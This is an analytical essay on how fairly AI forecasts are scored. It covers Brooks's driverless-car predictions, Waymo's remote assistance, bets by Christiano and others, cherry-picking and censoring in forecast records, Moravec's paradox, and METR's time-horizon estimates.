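Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is equally likely to happen in each of the 20 years from 2026 to 2045. The forecast "by the end of 2035" has a 50% chance of coming true. "No earlier than 2028" has a 90% chance, because it fails only if the event happens in 2026 or 2027. Both forecasts express the same belief, but the forecaster will look far more accurate with the second. That forecast would count as a success even if the event came in 2070 or never happened.

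Most of Brooks's forecasts have this advantage. His 2018 tables for cars and for robots and AI contain 39 dates, of which 28 are "no earlier than" and four are "not in my lifetime". Only an early arrival could prove those 32 wrong. The other seven are dates by which something had to happen.

The electric car forecast shows how generous this scoring can be. Brooks calls it "a solid prediction" but adds that it was probably "wildly optimistic", since sales are far below 30%. The freeway lane forecast also counts as a success because he got the date right. But in 2018 he expected driverless cars to spread through reserved lanes and districts, and Waymo's cars drive among human drivers instead.

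In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) said that he might change his rating of forecasts he had marked accurate if the events had still not happened years later. He had done this for one car forecast in another early scorecard, where he counted 14 forecasts as accurate, one as too pessimistic and, for the first time, one as too optimistic.

Still, a "no earlier than" forecast can be informative if it contradicts what well-informed people expect. In 2018 Ford was planning for driverless cars in 2021 and General Motors in 2019, and both were spending heavily. Believing Brooks instead would have saved them a lot of money. Such a forecast deserves less credit when few people expected an early arrival, as with robots that can bathe an elderly person.

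### Does Waymo's service break the 2032 forecast?

Brooks (2025) did not count Waymo's San Francisco service, mainly because remote staff help the cars. His 2018 forecast did not mention remote staff, but a note he added, dated January 2019, said that driverless meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". This was well before Waymo opened to the public, so he did not invent the rule to rescue a forecast that had already failed.

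But Waymo's remote staff answer questions from the cars rather than operate them in the usual sense, and a car can reject their advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026 about 70 staff were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Brooks had suspected in his 2021 scorecard that each car needed at least one full-time overseer.

These figures also allow a check on how often the cars need help. In January 2025 Brooks repeated reports that staff stepped in every one to two miles. Waymo's cars were driving over 4 million miles a week in early 2026, so at that rate they would have needed help 2 to 4 million times a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, so each would have had to answer a request every 11 to 21 seconds. That is very unlikely, and Waymo's California filings point to about one stop every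 200 miles.

The best evidence for Brooks's side is *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey. According to the report, all seven companies the office questioned, including Waymo, refused to say how often staff intervene. It also cites a federal investigation of an incident in which a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information. So a remote worker's advice can decide what a car does, even when the advice is wrong. But a taxi that occasionally follows bad advice still drives itself for nearly all of the journey.

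Brooks's other objection is that passengers can't choose exactly where to stop. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026) describes a Waymo that dropped him away from his house even after he had spent over 20 minutes with customer support. This is a real limit, but in 2018 he contrasted free choice with marked stops like those for buses, and Waymo's service is much closer to free choice.

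Brooks has a better defence in his 2018 post, where he said that his milestones meant "viable sustainable businesses", with owners making money. Waymo's parent company still reports large losses in the division that includes Waymo, so the 2032 forecast is still open on that strict reading. But Brooks modelled the forecast on Uber and Lyft, which were both losing money in 2018. The forecast was wrong about what passengers would be able to do. He expected the service to take at least 14 years and it took at most seven, so the wait ratio is no more than 0.5.

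### Other cautious forecasters, and a lost bet

Three other people were publicly cautious about driverless cars by early 2017. Steven Shladover, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in *Scientific American* in 2016 that cars that could drive themselves in every situation would not arrive until about 2075. It is too early to score that forecast. Todd Litman, of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute in Canada, expected self-driving cars to go on sale at a high price in the 2020s and to become common only decades later. No car on sale by December 2026 could drive itself everywhere, so even Litman may have been too optimistic about when sales would begin.

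Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, has the best record of the three. In January 2017 he said that no company was close to Level 5, but that several would probably have Level 4 cars working in specific places within a decade. Waymo, Baidu and Zoox all met that deadline. Because Pratt set a date for Level 4 as well as warning about Level 5, he could have been wrong by being too optimistic or too pessimistic.

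The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was more hopeful and lost money. *Self-driving car bets* (2023) describes his even-odds bet, made in early 2016, that people in ten American cities could hail a driverless car by July 2023. So many people disagreed that he made about a dozen similar bets. Waymo passed ten cities between February and October 2026, roughly three years late, which gives a wait ratio of about 1.4.

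Brooks's forecast of "no earlier than 2025" for ten cities was better, though he wrote it two years later and had more evidence. Christiano's error was also smaller than it might seem, because his dozen lost bets were all at even odds on one event. Most of the executives had been far more confident about much earlier dates.

### Brooks's forecasts with an end date

Brooks's seven forecasts with an end date are a harder test. Five were due by December 2026 or could be judged early.

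| Forecast | By | Brooks's verdict | Judged on the 2018 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics discuss the limits of deep learning | 2017 | Met | Already happening when he wrote it |
| The technical press reports those limits | 2018 | Met | Met |
| The popular press runs stories that the era of deep learning is over | 2020 | Met | Doubtful |
| People use a conversational agent with long-term context | 2025 | Too optimistic | Arguably met |
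| A "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" | 2027 | Met in 2023 | Right about the date, wrong about "beyond" |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | 2031 | In "grave danger" | Not yet due |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2040 | Open | Not yet due |

For the claim about the popular press, Brooks relied mainly on an article in *The Economist* headlined "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in". Reporting that AI has limitations is different from declaring the era of deep learning over. Even if stories declaring it over had been common, they would have been wrong, since its biggest successes were still to come.

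Brooks may have judged his forecast about the conversational agent too harshly. In January 2026 he marked it as too optimistic because language models had no lasting memory beyond the text they were given. But in 2025 OpenAI had enabled ChatGPT to draw on a user's earlier conversations. Whether that amounts to "long-term context" is debatable, though it is close to what he described in 2018.

### What Brooks expected of language models and code

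In January 2026, Brooks asked himself whether he had seen large language models coming and answered "No and yes". The "yes" refers to his 2018 prediction that a new big thing "beyond" deep learning would appear between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers on it. The timing fits, since ChatGPT became a sensation in 2023 and the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind it, dates from 2017. But language models are deep learning, and Brooks himself describes them as built on the same kind of network with many more layers, so they can't be the thing he predicted.

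Brooks had forecast that something important would come, but he dismissed an early version of it. In January 2021 he saw no real candidate for the next big thing, although OpenAI had released GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, the year before. He compared GPT-3 to a ouija board and thought its rambling would keep it out of any serious product. When a reader objected, he replied that neither GPT-3 nor transformers would have a significant or lasting impact, and promised to admit it if he was wrong.

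Brooks was no better at forecasting what would follow. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quoted his warning that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner". Nearly three years later, it had not come. In January 2025, he doubted that larger models would keep getting much better. By September 2026, AI was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI's agents had solved a famous problem about fluid flow.

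Brooks's forecasts about jobs were more accurate. He wrote in January 2025 that AI was not on the verge of eliminating coding as a job, and companies still employ programmers, though fewer young ones. He also correctly expected that humanoid robots would not displace anyone soon. Marcus, another sceptic, made a similar forecast about humanoids for 2025, and expected AI agents to be unreliable "except possibly in very narrow use cases". That exception makes the forecast about agents hard to refute, because a critic can call almost any success narrow.

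Brooks's method helps explain why he did well on cars and badly on language. It is based on how long engineers take to perfect a product and how slowly owners replace machines. This suits cars, but it suits chatbots less well because they run on computers and phones that people already own. The method also provides no way to predict a large gain in ability from training a bigger network on more text. In a 2017 essay, Brooks called the success of deep learning "an isolated event" and warned against expecting similar gains to follow regularly.

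In *Four Time Scales*, Brooks later extended the argument about slow adoption to software, which he says typically takes 20 years or more to scale up. His example is Linux, a free operating system that dates from 1991 but that Microsoft adopted only in 2012. When a reader suggested that such cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people in every earlier wave had made the same mistake. Past delays are good evidence that adoption will be slow, but they count for less once faster adoption has been measured. Two years after ChatGPT came out, AI was already writing a substantial share of American programmers' new Python code. Brooks may still be right that reshaping the whole economy takes decades.

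Good judgement about cars therefore did not carry over to what AI could do with language and code. Christiano's excessive optimism about cars did not carry over to mathematics either. In early 2022 he gave only about an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The squared gap between that forecast and the outcome is 0.85, compared with 0.25 for his even-odds bet on driverless cars.

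## Is it cherry-picking to cite only the forecasts that were too cautious?

A writer could make Christiano seem to expect too much of AI by quoting only his driverless-car bets, or too little by quoting only his Olympiad forecast. Writers can select from the whole record of AI forecasts in the same way. Some people argue that forecasters kept underestimating deep learning, so today's forecasts are probably also too late. Critics respond by citing forecasts about driverless cars and radiologists that came too early. The examples on both sides are mostly accurate, but they can still be an unfair sample of the record.

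### The case for expecting more surprises

Ajeya Cotra made the argument soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, in a post she drafted with the journalist Kelsey Piper for the blog Planned Obsolescence. "I think many experts will soon be surprised yet again," she wrote. Her best evidence was a mid-2021 contest in which superforecasters predicted AI's test scores for June 2022. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the best model got 68%. On MATH they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model got 50%.

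Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the same MATH result in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He concluded from the past decade that "you should never bet against deep learning".

The argument has four steps:

1. Forecasters said in advance what deep learning would achieve by certain dates.
2. Deep learning usually did better than they said.
3. Forecasters have not corrected this error.
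4. The forecast now in question, such as a date for AGI, is of the same kind as the ones that were too late.

Forecasters did commit to predictions about benchmarks in advance, and deep learning did beat them. But Cotra reported errors in both directions, noting that AI had progressed more slowly than researchers expected in games and robotics. Aschenbrenner wrote, without any such exception, that sceptics had been wrong "over and over again", and supported this with a note about three of them. One was the economist Bryan Caplan, who bet in January 2023 that no AI would get an A on his midterm exams by 2029. GPT-4 got an A two months later. The note doesn't mention anyone who lost money by trusting deep learning, as Christiano did on driverless cars.

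But Aschenbrenner's main argument doesn't depend on these examples. He extended the trends in computing power and efficiency, and a trend can be a good guide whether or not forecasters usually err in one direction.

Forecasters may no longer make the same error. Jacob Steinhardt, the researcher who ran the 2021 contest, made his own forecasts in mid-2022 for the following July. The MATH result was slightly below his median forecast, at the 41st percentile, and the MMLU result was slightly above, at the 66th. These results show no consistent bias in either direction, though two forecasts from one person are weak evidence.

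Dates for AGI have also moved in both directions. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus put AGI 50 years away in 2020. By February 2026 the median was 2033, two years later than it had been a year before. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it immediately, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that they are learning too slowly. The reversal suggests that the run had stopped, at least on Metaculus.

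Correcting for past surprises is hard. On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast that by the end of the year AI would be able to succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. In February a new model was measured at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. In November METR, where Cotra works, reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Because the tasks differ, this doesn't settle which forecast was better, but 27 hours is much closer to her January forecast.

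### The critics' examples

The computer scientist Mitchell (2021) began *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* with three forecasts for 2020. A *Guardian* headline predicted that each reader would become "a permanent backseat driver", Business Insider forecast 10 million self-driving cars, and Musk forecast a million self-driving Teslas. "None of these predictions has come true," she wrote. But Business Insider's forecast had come true by its own definition, which included partly automated cars.

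Mitchell used the missed dates to introduce four fallacies that make people overconfident. One is to treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. Another is to describe programs with words such as "learn" and "understand", and then take those words literally. These fallacies would be reasons to expect errors even without the example of driverless cars. But she also placed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, about a year and a half before ChatGPT came out.

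Gary Marcus used the same kind of evidence in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He cited Hinton's forecast about radiologists and the trouble with driverless cars to argue that deep learning isn't good enough where a single error can kill someone. That warning was fair, but he extended it to language models, which he thought were "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". A year later GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, nearly twice GPT-3's 44%.

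In 2025 Marcus's *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* again cited Hinton's and Musk's forecasts, this time in reply to two founders of Anthropic, who expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners by 2026 or early 2027. Marcus called this "absurd beyond words", partly because such science is "a lot harder than driving", which nobody had reliably solved. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the idea was clearly not absurd. Marcus can still point out that people chose that problem, and that he had doubted AI would both conceive and carry out such work on its own.

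The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* that deep learning researchers had long been predicting the end of various professions and the arrival of driverless cars, and added, "We're still waiting." They conceded that these researchers had often proved sceptics wrong, but warned that "the past doesn't predict the future".

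Earlier victories over sceptics don't show that the next bold forecast is right, but that warning also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples. The late arrival of driverless cars doesn't show that the next forecast is wrong. Their argument about causes is better. Deep learning was most widely used for jobs such as choosing advertisements, where a mistake does almost no harm, so researchers got used to calling a problem solved once a program did well on a benchmark. In a car or a hospital, one failure can be catastrophic. This explains why driverless cars would take longer than a demonstration suggests, but it gives no reason to expect a similar delay in mathematics.

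The critics also inferred from the delays in driverless cars that AI in general was limited, and that inference has held up badly. The Economist's *An understanding of AI’s limitations is starting to sink in* also cited cars and radiologists, and reported that researchers were starting to wonder whether the technology had "hit a wall". Language models then improved enormously. Cotra's expectation of further surprises was a better guide to progress in language and mathematics, though it would have been a poor guide to progress in robots.

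### How the choice of examples decides the answer

Levermore's count of the 2016 survey, as it stood in February 2023, can support either side.

| Tasks a writer cites | What they seem to show |
|---|---|
| The six that AI did before their median dates | Researchers expect too little |
| The four that AI had not done by their median dates | Researchers expect too much |
| All eight whose median dates had passed | AI had done half, as it should for dates with a 50% chance |
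| All 32 | AI had done ten, and researchers had expected about nine |

Even if the researchers had judged every probability correctly, a writer could have found some forecasts that looked too cautious and others that looked too optimistic. Levermore estimated the chance that the researchers had given each task of being done by then. For the 24 tasks with later dates, those chances add up to about four early successes, and there were six. For the eight tasks whose dates had passed, they imply about three failures, and there were four.

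Scott Alexander looked at all 32 tasks in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* and found it hard to reach "any conclusion other than 'just right'". That holds for the total, but the evidence on whether the forecasts leaned early or late is fragile. Levermore's stretched forecasts scored only slightly better than the shortened ones, and the two sets would have scored about the same if Levermore had decided that AI could already write a history essay that would earn high marks in school. A reader of Levermore's article objected that it could, and another had a teacher mark an essay by ChatGPT, which got 5 out of 9.

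### Errors that nobody can see yet

Censoring hides some errors completely and the size of others. Take a forecast from 2016 that something will happen in 2045. By 2026, it can be shown wrong only if the event has already happened, which would make the forecast too late. If the event will actually happen in 2070, nobody will know that the forecast was too early until 2045 has passed. So in long-range forecasts like this one, all the known errors are dates that were too late, whichever way forecasters tend to err.

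A forecast for 2020 that has still not come true has the opposite problem. It was clearly too early, but nobody knows by how much.

Suppose a panel made ten forecasts in 2016 and its errors will eventually balance. Five events happen earlier than forecast and five later, by a total of 27 years in each direction.

| Forecast | Year named | Event happens | True error | What a scorer can see in 2026 |
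|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2018 | 2017 | 1 year too late | The same |
| B | 2019 | 2022 | 3 years too early | The same |
| C | 2020 | 2019 | 1 year too late | The same |
| D | 2020 | 2028 | 8 years too early | At least 6 years too early |
| E | 2022 | 2027 | 5 years too early | At least 4 years too early |
| F | 2025 | 2021 | 4 years too late | The same |
| G | 2030 | 2024 | 6 years too late | The same |
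| H | 2035 | 2040 | 5 years too early | Nothing |
| I | 2040 | 2025 | 15 years too late | The same |
| J | 2045 | 2051 | 6 years too early | Nothing |

Someone who averages the panel's errors in 2026 for the six events that have happened will find that its forecasts were on average four years too late. A critic who collects missed dates, which are B, D and E, will conclude that the panel always expects too much. Both are wrong about the panel, although they have reported their cases correctly.

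Choosing forecasts by the year they named, rather than by what happened, avoids cherry-picking. Six of the ten named a year before 2026. Three of those six events came in time and three did not, which correctly suggests that the forecasts did not lean towards being too early or too late. Counting these cases is safer than averaging their errors, because an event forecast for two years ahead can come at most two years early but any number of years late.

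By this rule, the 2016 survey's forecasts now look, if anything, too cautious, since AI has done at least 13 and perhaps more than 20 of the 28 tasks that are due.

A forecaster can also hide a miss by naming a new date. A radiologist complained in The New Republic that predictions like Hinton's "can always be updated", since Hinton had given deep learning another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists. Hinton can make a new forecast, but a scorer should still count the old one. His five-year forecast from 2016 has a wait ratio of at least 2, and the later one stays open until the 2030s.

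### Striking quotations and mixed claims

People repeat memorable forecasts, and confident mistakes are the most memorable. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists appears in both of Marcus's essays, in The New Republic, in Prospect and in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. A reader who finds it in all five has still seen only one forecast. Marcus's 2025 essay opens with a quotation that nobody said, about AI overtaking Nobel laureates within three years. He immediately explains that it is a composite, but a reader could easily remember it as another failed promise.

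People who cite forecasts that were too cautious also pick their favourite examples. Caplan's lost bet is memorable because he had never lost a public bet before, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to how often his scepticism was wrong.

Both sides also confuse forecasts of capability with forecasts of displacement. Hinton's forecast was about capability, but Marcus's 2022 reply that "not a single radiologist has been replaced" was about displacement. People make the opposite mistake when they take a rapid rise in exam scores as evidence that AI will soon replace office workers. If forecasts of capability were all too late and forecasts of displacement all too early, each side could support its view with accurate examples.

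### Do sellers' promises count?

People who expect fast progress can reasonably say that promises from a company with something to sell aren't forecasts. Leaving out those promises removes much of the critics' evidence, including eight of the nine driverless-car forecasts in the earlier table and all of Musk's.

But plenty of too-early forecasts were not product announcements. Hinton was giving his opinion about radiology at a conference. The researchers who gave even odds that machines would fold laundry by 2021 and drive trucks by 2026 were mostly academics, and Christiano was betting his own money.

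Anyone who ignores the carmakers' failed forecasts because they had a product to sell should also ignore the forecasts of sellers who turned out to be right. 80,000 Hours warns that the leaders of AI companies have an incentive to hype their work, but adds that they have been "among the most right about recent progress". Some of the earliest dates for AGI come from these same leaders, who were predicting it within two to five years, so the record of other sellers is the right comparison for judging those dates.

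### Should recent scored forecasts count for more?

Recent tournament forecasts deserve more weight than a remark from 2016 because they concern the kind of AI that exists now. But if the newest evidence counts most, it also matters that the error in benchmark forecasts had shrunk by 2025. Hardly any of the tournament forecasts were about cars or robots.

The causes of the errors also matter. Epoch AI examined why respondents to the 2025 survey had forecast too low a score on Cybench, a hacking test. It found that some had not extended the existing trend, while others had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny. The second group may have been right about what the models could do, even though they were wrong about what companies would report.

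According to Astral Codex Ten, the date in Cotra's 2020 forecast was so late because she underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Participants in the 2022 tournament made a similar mistake when they expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million. A forecaster who knows this can use a better growth rate. Making the date even earlier because past forecasts were too late would correct the same error twice.

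### Which past forecasts are relevant?

Someone predicting next year's score on a coding test can use the record of forecasts about such tests and leave out driverless cars, because that record is more relevant. This isn't cherry-picking as long as the record includes the forecasts that were too high.

A date for AGI is harder to judge, because which past forecasts are relevant depends on the definition of AGI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) requires AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already in use on a large scale. This includes physical work and deployment, so it is fair for the paper to cite missed dates for driverless cars. The paper multiplies the chances of ten necessary steps and gets 0.4%, but the missed dates have little effect on that result. It gives cheap, capable robots a 60% chance, and making that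 step certain would raise the total only to 0.7%. Its lowest figure, 16%, is the chance that running such an AI would cost less than $25 an hour, which the record of driverless cars doesn't help us judge.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that deployment is what matters in general, because AI brings benefits and harms when people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they report that institutions that predict crime or child abuse mostly use simple statistical methods that are decades old, largely for safety reasons. If AI has to spread through many institutions like these before it changes much, the record of slow deployment is the relevant one.

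Aschenbrenner thinks that automating AI research alone could be enough. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, the companies that build it can speed up their own progress and remove the remaining obstacles to automating everything else. They wouldn't need permits, or customers willing to change their habits. On that view, forecasts about coding and mathematics are the most relevant, and slow adoption in hospitals matters much less.

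Counting old forecasts cannot settle this disagreement, which is about how AI will affect the world. It is cherry-picking to use forecasts about language models to conclude that all AI forecasts are too cautious, or to use forecasts about driverless cars and radiologists to conclude that AI in general is overhyped. A narrower claim is not cherry-picked if it rests on every forecast of the relevant kind.

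### What a fair sample would need

A fair sample would follow a rule set before anyone looked at the results, such as including every dated forecast about AI in certain newspapers, company statements and surveys between 2012 and 2020. Each entry would keep its original date and any hedges, and be labelled as a forecast of capability, deployment or displacement. The sample would exclude vague forecasts, such as Herbert Simon's famous prediction from the 1950s that machines would handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future", which Open Philanthropy (2016) found gave no explicit date.

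The scorer would count every forecast whose date had passed, including those whose events still hadn't happened, and list forecasts that weren't yet due separately. Sellers' promises would also be listed separately. Forecasts that depend on the same development, such as Musk's, would together count as one case or close to it.

Forecasters are poor judges of their own records. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list their past successes to show that they were well calibrated. They include Allyn-Feuer's 2016 forecast that Level 4 cars would not be in or near commercial use by 2021, although Waymo's Phoenix taxis were open to the public by then. Allyn-Feuer acknowledges that other predictions went less well but doesn't list them. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 confident predictions for 2025 as correct, though a critic could dispute loosely worded ones, such as his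 forecast about AI agents.

The State of AI Report avoids some cherry-picking by publishing its forecasts in advance and grading its misses too. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine forecasts, including one that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model. But a fair sample needs long-range forecasts as well as short ones, because one-year forecasts can't reveal an error like that of the Putnam contest forecast, which was about 25 years too late.

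Showing that forecasts tend to be too cautious also takes many cases. If the true rate at which some kind of forecast gave too late a date were 70%, a scorer would need about 50 independent cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the tendency by the usual statistical standard. If the true rate were 60%, it would take about 200. The 2016 survey has 28 tasks whose median dates have passed, and many of those are not independent because they depended on the same few advances.

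## Are forecasts too early for physical tasks and too late for digital ones?

People who cite driverless cars as evidence that forecasts are too early and people who cite mathematics as evidence that they are too late could both be right, if the error depends on the type of task. Forecasts may be too early for physical tasks, where a machine has to move about or handle objects (driving, laundry, LEGO), and too late for digital tasks, where it only has to take in and produce information (coding, exams, reading X-rays). The record gives this claim some support for capability, though on few cases, and hardly any for deployment or displacement.

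### Moravec's paradox

The theory behind the claim comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Others named this contrast Moravec's paradox.

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes a surprise from the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do both very efficiently. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than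 100,000 years old, and people don't realise they are bad at it because until recently they had no competition.

Moravec's paradox is about which tasks are hard for machines, and doesn't by itself imply any error in forecasts. Forecasters who accepted it could give physical tasks later dates. Their forecasts will be too early for physical tasks and too late for digital ones only if they judge a task's difficulty for machines by its difficulty for people. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, suggests why they might. People tend to call a task hard when the best performers are far better than the average one. Some mathematicians are ten times as productive as others, but nearly everyone can pick up a glass, so that seems easy. Erdil thinks nearly everyone can do it because evolution has optimised the skill so heavily, which also makes it hard to copy.

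The 2016 survey fits this account. Researchers expected machines to take more than six times as long to succeed at the Putnam contest as at laundry, but the two took about equally long, if Physical Intelligence's laundry robots are good enough to count as a success.

Moravec knew about the paradox but made the same mistake. In 1991 he expected general-purpose robots from about 2000 to 2010, and thought some would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. Even if the deadline is taken as the end of 2010, that forecast has a wait ratio of at least 1.8. He expected reasoning programs to be "quite superhuman" in 40 years, or about 2031, and by 2026 AI was already solving famous open problems in mathematics. A lack of computing power doesn't explain why the robots haven't arrived, because Moravec thought the first generation would need a billion operations per second, and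 an ordinary phone now far exceeds that.

Erdil also narrows the theory by taking training data into account. The human genome holds far too little information to specify the brain's 100 trillion or so connections, so evolution must have shaped how the brain learns more than what it knows. Machines can make up for worse learning methods by training on more data than a person meets in a lifetime. The tasks that take longest to automate should therefore be those that evolution has optimised and for which training data are scarce. In December 2024 Erdil predicted that AI would automate much of mathematics, scientific research and software engineering before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. That order has held so far, but Erdil gave no dates, so his prediction can't be judged too early or too late.

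### An objection to the paradox

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Thousands of tasks, such as measuring the brightness of an image, are easy for both people and machines, and nobody discusses them. Others, such as predicting share prices, are hard for both, and few serious researchers work on them. The paradox looks true because the remaining tasks are all easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse.

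This is a good objection to the paradox as a law about all tasks. It is weaker against a claim about forecasts, because most forecasts that give a date are about tasks that interest researchers.

Narayanan's historical objection is harder to answer. Recognising objects was a standard example of the paradox until about 2012, when deep learning suddenly made machines much better at it. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind it before Moravec's book appeared. If the paradox didn't help people foresee that breakthrough, they can't use it to rule out a similar one in handling objects.

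### The cases, sorted

The table sorts the main forecasts in the record. In the last column, forecasts that depend on the same technology count as one case, so all the promises about driverless cars count once in each row.

| Type of forecast | Main cases | Direction of error | Independent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, capability | Laundry, LEGO, the 5 km race, truck driving, Level 5 cars | Mostly too early, but the race was on time | About 3 (hands, legs, driving) |
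| Physical, deployment | Driverless cars, laundry machines, humanoids | Mostly too early, but Brooks's 2032 taxi forecast was too late | About 2 (cars, robots) |
| Physical, displacement | Truck drivers | Too early | 1 |
| Digital, capability | Exams, mathematics, coding, games, medical images | Too late for language and mathematics, too early for several games and for medical images | About 3 |
| Digital, deployment | The chatbots of 2016, IBM's Watson, AI's share of code, AI companies' revenue | Too early for chatbots and code, too late for revenue, and Watson arrived on time but disappointed | About 3 (old chatbots, Watson, modern language models) |
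| Digital, displacement | Radiologists, and the general job losses that Forrester and Gartner forecast | Too early | About 2 |

Only the two capability rows show forecasts that were too early for physical tasks and too late for digital ones, and each row has exceptions. Forecasts of displacement were too early for both kinds of task, and so were most forecasts of deployment. The best-known examples therefore exaggerate the difference. Comparing the Putnam contest with Lyft's fleet, for instance, sets a digital capability against a physical deployment, so the result could be explained by the difference between digital and physical tasks or by the difference between capability and deployment.

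The 2016 survey is a cleaner test because all its questions were about capability, but only three of its 32 tasks are plainly physical. Robots managed the race on time, are overdue on LEGO and may be overdue on laundry. Even if laundry counts as a miss, two misses out of three would not be surprising, because three tasks that each had a 50% chance of being done by their median dates would produce at least two misses half the time. Of the 25 digital tasks whose median dates have passed, AI has clearly done 12 (48%) and may have done as many as 21 (84%). The range for the physical tasks is 33% to 67%, so the two overlap.

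When Levermore concluded in 2023 that robotics was behind forecast, laundry was the only physical task whose median date had passed. All four digital tasks that AI has clearly failed to do on time are games, and it may have failed mainly because laboratories lost interest in games. Without these four tasks, the digital forecasts would look much more cautious.

### Fast robots and disappointing software

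Robots have improved quickly at running. At Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoids, in April 2025, only six of 21 robots finished, according to Smithsonian Magazine (2026), and the winner took 2 hours 40 minutes. A year later the winning time was just over 50 minutes. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reported that about 40% of the robots in the second race, including the winner, steered themselves. A remotely controlled robot finished two minutes before the winner, but the scoring rules favoured autonomy.

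In August a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. According to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?*, robots at the same games also beat the men's records for 400 metres, 1,500 metres and the high jump. But a robot that had finished in 8.86 seconds a day earlier hit a padded barrier at the finish and fell, with sparks flying from its waist. In ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026), the engineer Dennis Hong said the fall raised harder questions, such as whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

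Machines have also done well in other sports. In 2022 a drone from the University of Zurich won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, and in 2025 a drone from Delft beat former champions in Abu Dhabi. Google DeepMind's table tennis robot won 13 of 29 matches in a 2024 study, though it lost to every advanced player. These results count against the idea that all physical skills are hard for machines. They are of little use for measuring forecast errors, because hardly anyone had published predictions of when they would happen.

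Several digital products disappointed, including the chatbots that Microsoft and Facebook promoted in 2016 as a replacement for many apps. Gartner forecast that year that by 2020 the average person would have more conversations with bots than with their spouse. Most of those bots followed scripts and failed when a customer said something unexpected. Facebook closed its assistant, M, in January 2018 after relying on people to handle many of its requests. ChatGPT arrived less than five years later, so anyone who took the failures of 2018 as a guide to the next decade was far too cautious, even though people who expected chatbots to take over by 2020 had been too early.

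IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, and the company promised its first medical products within 18 to 24 months. It announced some on schedule in 2013. But the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson system to advise cancer doctors and never used it to treat patients. IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022. Narayanan cites Watson as a system that excelled in narrow demonstrations and failed when real situations departed from its training. Watson was software, but it ran into much the same problem as driverless cars.

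AI has also affected office employment more slowly than its test scores would suggest. The evaluation group METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an AI able to do eight-hour tasks can't necessarily do a professional's eight-hour workday. METR's test tasks are closer to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do without knowing the company.

### METR's comparison across domains

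The best numerical comparison of progress in different fields is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It estimates each AI system's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the system completes half the time. METR chose nine existing benchmarks that had public scores and some estimate of human times. For most of them it assumed that success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

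chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here h is the system's horizon, t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR used a β of 0.6 for benchmarks that published only an overall score. With that value, a system with a one-hour horizon has a 77% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 23% chance of completing a four-hour task.

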